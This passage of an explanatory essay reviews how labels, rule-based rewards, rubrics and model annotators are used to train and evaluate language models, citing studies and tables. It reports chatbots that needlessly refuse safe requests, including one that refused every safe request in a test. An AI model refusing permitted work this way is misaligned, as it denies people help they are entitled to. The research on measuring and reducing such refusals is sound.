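Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that adding more labels can't make up for failing to check them. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets did not improve on their starting model, while adding checked ones kept raising the score. Reversing the labels that their checks had rejected also helped, so more than half of those labels were probably wrong. Their reward model with 1.7 billion parameters got a higher average score than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. But much of the public data had labels from AI, and language models did most of the checking, so this is evidence for good labels in general, not specifically for careful human labelling.

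Once a developer knows about a shared error, a small amount of targeted data can help reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained reward models on pairs of replies in which the one with extra jargon, padding or flattery was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their overall RewardBench score hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed both the error and the improvement.

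## Giving the instructions to a model instead

If a requester can write rules that thousands of strangers can follow, a language model may be able to follow them too. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, use this argument to replace most of the safety labelling for an OpenAI chatbot. They point out that researchers already have to give labellers specific rules and worked examples, and a good prompt needs both too. OpenAI's plan to have models learn directly from its Model Spec relies on the same idea.

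The argument has four premises:

1. The requester wants somebody to apply a standard, not to give an opinion.
2. The written instructions contain the whole standard.
3. The model follows the instructions and not its own idea of what the words mean.
4. The model makes few mistakes, or the requester can find the ones it makes.

The first premise excludes descriptive labelling. A model can guess what people find offensive, but the requester needs answers from real people to check the guess.

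As an example of the trouble with labellers, Mu and colleagues describe an experiment on requests about self-harm. Some labellers favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. The instructions lacked a rule about local phone numbers, which would have fixed the problem for people as well as for a model. The advantage of a model is that it can regrade everything as soon as the rule changes, without the expense of paying people to relabel.

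### How rule-based rewards work

OpenAI's method starts with a policy on which requests the chatbot should answer, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy.

1. **Split the policy into statements.** The researchers wrote 21 yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". Sparrow's developers had also separated their rules, but asked people about each one.
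2. **Rank the combinations.** If someone asks how to build a bomb, the best reply apologises and says it can't help. A judgemental refusal ranks lower, and bomb-making instructions rank lowest.
3. **Grade each statement.** A language model, the grader, reads the reply and estimates the probability that the statement is true.
4. **Fit the weights.** For each prompt, a model writes four replies of different quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. A program then finds weights that put them in the right order.
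5. **Train the chatbot.** The weighted grades are added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only about helpfulness.

Writing g for a grade and w for its weight,

total reward = reward model's score + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Suppose the reward model gives a good refusal 1.0 and bomb-making instructions 1.5. The grader puts the probability of forbidden content at 0.02 for the refusal and 0.98 for the instructions. Each probability is multiplied by a weight of −2 and added to the reward model's score, giving totals of 0.96 for the refusal and −0.46 for the instructions. The refusal now leads by 1.42 points. The fitting program penalises any pair in which the better reply leads by less than 1 point, so this pair would incur no penalty.

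The researchers labelled 518 replies themselves to test and improve the grader's prompts. For comparison, they also had people give about 23,500 ratings, one for each of four replies to nearly 5,900 training prompts. The difference in work is smaller than the difference between 518 and 23,500, because the researchers judged each statement separately. Even if they skipped statements that were irrelevant to a given type of reply, they gave about 7,600 answers, though a yes or no is probably quicker to give than a rating.

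Only the largest grader, which was about the size of GPT-4, was accurate enough to rely on.

| Grader | Computing power used, relative to the largest | Average accuracy | "Says it can't comply" | "Complete and accurate answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 44% | 6% | 37% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68% | 94% | 62% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 75% | 29% | 65% |
| Large | 100% | 94% | 98% | 83% |

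Accuracy on a single statement sometimes fell sharply with a larger grader, so a requester has to test each statement on the model that will do the grading. The largest grader did worst at judging whether an answer was complete and accurate, probably because that requires knowledge of the subject, whereas spotting an apology requires only reading the text. The researchers adjusted the prompts using the same 518 replies, so accuracy on new replies may be a little lower.

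### Whether the comparison with labellers is fair

Researchers who knew the policy then judged replies from three chatbots without being told which chatbot wrote each one. The F1 score combines the two percentages in the table as 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either is low.

| Training | Replies with no unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
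| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The people who made the safety labels had good, detailed scoring instructions. A perfect refusal scored 7, a wordy one scored less and forbidden content scored 1. The labellers had also worked on similar prompts for months, and the researchers checked samples of their work every week.

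The instructions for collecting replies were weaker. Labellers had to obtain four varied replies to each prompt, but nobody told them how often the replies to a safe request should include a needless refusal. Only a third of the sets included one, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The first chatbot trained on this data refused every safe request in the test. The researchers repaired the data by adding refusals to the sets that lacked them, and the score of 91.7 is for the repaired version.

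The comparison still favours the rules in two ways. The researchers designed the replies used to fit the weights so that every set had the right mix, which the labellers' sets did not. The human labels also affected the reward only through a reward model, where they made up just 1% of the data, while the rules added to the reward directly. To find out whether people or the model judge better, the researchers would have needed people to grade the same statements about the same replies, with weights fitted in the same way.

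The choice of F1 also matters, because it weights a needless refusal the same as an unsafe reply. On this measure, the chatbot with no safety labels beat the one with human labels, and its 1.3-point gap behind the rule-based one could easily be chance. A company that cared mostly about unsafe replies might prefer the chatbot trained on human labels, which gave none in this test. I think the comparison is a fair test of two complete methods, and it shows that the rules greatly reduced needless refusals, but it doesn't show that a model applies instructions better than a labeller.

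Developers can also combine the rules with human labels. In a test with smaller chatbots, adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

### Rubrics as rewards

OpenAI's rules covered one policy, but many tasks need different criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question in a large medical and scientific set. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, based on a reference answer and marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge model decides which items an answer meets. In the version in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies rubrics to essay feedback, the reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items.

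The weights in a rubric can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a rubric for the earlier painkiller question has three criteria: the correct dose (weight 5), a warning about other medicines that contain the same drug (2) and a friendly tone (1). The blunt reply meets only the first criterion and scores 5/8, while the friendly reply meets only the other two and scores 3/8. If the dose had a weight of 2, the friendly reply would win by 3/5 to 2/5. Someone still has to decide how much a wrong dose matters, as they do when people label the answers.

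Training on rubrics can be cheap once experts have written them. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. The judge model cost about $12. The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions, so the true gain is probably smaller.

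Having a model write the rubrics saves more work but can change the standard. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on model-written rubrics correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores based on human-written ones. The model's rubrics were closest to the human standard when it had seen human-written rubrics for similar questions.

### Whether the instructions contain the standard

Labellers often learn part of the standard from training and discussion, which a model doesn't receive. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives an example from research on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.78. Other people who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43.

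Tai and Li gave these instructions to a language model and studied its mistakes. Under one rule, statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do counted as giving no credit to anyone, but another rule allowed credit for future actions. After they resolved the conflict, the model's F1 score for statements that share credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on new items. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds.

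Tai and Li found another gap in instructions for classifying political violence in Pakistan. A body with bullet wounds counted as an assassination, even if nothing suggested that the killer had chosen that victim. Clarifying this rule and the one for "other" events raised the F1 score for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54. So a model can be a useful pilot labeller, because it can't fill gaps in the instructions with what the team said in a meeting. But a rule written to help one model with the credit task made a second model perform worse on it, so the requester needs to test changes on the model that will do the labelling. Tai and Li didn't check whether people labelled better with the new wording.

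Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested clearer instructions on both people and models. For a task about foreign leaders' domestic politics, more explicit rules raised agreement among three people from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models agreed with those people almost as well, at 0.54 to 0.64, while two small older models did worse with the longer rules. The three people were the researchers, who had already labelled the same texts. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from knowing what the new rules meant, but that doesn't explain why the models improved.

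#### Refining guidelines written for people

In May 2026, Kim, Kim and Aizawa tested whether models could use and improve guidelines written for people (*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*). The models marked terms such as diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts. Adding the original guidelines to a short prompt raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.27 in most comparisons. GPT-5's score on one disease dataset rose from 0.46 to 0.73.

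The researchers then imitated a pilot round. A model labelled ten abstracts, compared its answers with gold labels and found its most common kind of mistake. To prevent that mistake, it added a general rule with exceptions to the guidelines. The process continued until the score stopped rising. In one case, the model had missed seven conditions, many of them in lists of symptoms, and with a new rule it missed only one.

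On 100 other abstracts, the refined guidelines raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03, and only Gemini's gains were statistically significant on every dataset. The new rules also caused new mistakes. Ten abstracts are too few to show most edge cases, and small pilots with human labellers have the same problem. The large gain came from guidelines that people had already spent years developing.

### Whether models follow the instructions

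A model can give the right label without using the definition, because it has already learned a meaning for the label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". When labelling reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original meanings 56% of the time. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the new definitions about 25% of the time in a smaller test.

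Human labellers might also struggle with such perverse instructions, but the experiment had no human group for comparison. The models are also old by current standards. Still, the problem could affect real tasks that give an ordinary word a special meaning, such as using "dog" to include wolves.

Worked examples influenced the models more than definitions did. When Mistral-7B had new definitions but examples labelled the old way, its F1 score under the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70. Training models on existing labels made them keep to the old meanings even more. A requester who changes a rule therefore also needs to change the examples and any training data.

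More detailed instructions can improve accuracy without solving this problem, as He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) found for political events in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) warn of the opposite failure, in which models confidently apply a wrong definition, so a requester can't count on a model to notice a mistake in the rules.

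Judges that use rubrics have similar trouble. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model judges often failed to change their verdict when the researchers reversed either the answer or the criterion. The researchers could also partly predict the judges' scores from the rubric alone. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even a perfect judge would give higher scores on criteria that are easier to meet.

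### Mistakes that models share with people and with each other

Categories that are difficult for human labellers can also be difficult for models. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, July 2026) compared 24 linguistics students with three models on sentences from TED talks. Both groups decided whether a sentence expressed an opinion or feeling and, if so, whether it showed an emotion, judged a person or assessed a thing. An experienced researcher's labels served as the gold standard. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

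| Who was compared | Any opinion or feeling | Emotion | Judging a person | Assessing a thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Each model and researcher | 0.30–0.35 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.30–0.33 |

The models did better than the students on all three specific categories, but still did not do well. Judging a person was the hardest category for the students and for two of the models. The students disagreed partly because the guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied. For example, two students disagreed about whether "I think it's been a weird 100 years" judged people or assessed a thing. Using a more capable model wouldn't settle which reading the requester wants.

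Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern across 14 political science tasks. Thirteen models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the three human labellers as on texts the labellers agreed on. This supports the view that unclear texts and rules cause many disagreements, whether people or models do the labelling.

Models can also share mistakes that people don't make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five automatic judges with human raters on essays. For cohesion, the judges gave exactly the right score 36% to 45% of the time, close to the human raters' 45%. For grammar, they were exactly right only 0.4% to 19% of the time, compared with 50% for people. The 0.4% figure suggests that one judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient.

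#### One added sentence

A small change to the instructions may correct a consistent bias. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggested website improvements were useful. The model approved 43% of the suggestions that human experts had rejected. When the researchers added one sentence encouraging it to be more conservative, its agreement with the experts' majority vote, measured by kappa, rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

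This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the experts judged only 43 suggestions. If chance agreement was about 50%, agreeing on two more suggestions would produce the whole gain. Changing the model made a bigger difference, with GPT-5.5 reaching 0.59.

The experts had to agree on a standard before the model could copy it. When they first labelled the suggestions independently, their kappa with each other was 0.38. After they discussed their disagreements, it was 0.72, which the researchers treat as the most a judge could be expected to reach.

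### The work left for people

People still have to write the rules, decide the edge cases and make the gold labels. Models can help find where this work is needed. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label the data and sending people the items on which the models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) similarly uses disagreement to decide where experts spend their time.

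Checking only the items on which models disagree saves effort, but it misses shared mistakes, as does returning only disputed items to experts. The requester therefore also needs gold labels for a random sample of the items on which the models agree. Those labels shouldn't come from another model that is likely to make the same mistakes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that weak judges couldn't tell expert human writing from a model's, so automatic checks that rely on such judges may miss differences that experts would notice.

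When a model's answer differs from a gold label, a person has to work out why. Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten examples of each common mistake and choosing between four explanations:

- The rule is clear and the model got it wrong, so the requester should improve the prompt or use another model.
- The gold label is wrong or inconsistent, so the requester should check the labels.
- The rule is unclear but its purpose is known, so the requester should rewrite it.
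- The existing rules don't settle the case, so somebody with knowledge of the subject has to make a new decision.

In the Pakistan data, human labellers classified nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li did not rewrite the rule for these cases. A rewrite might have made the model match more of the existing labels, but those labels couldn't show which answer was right.
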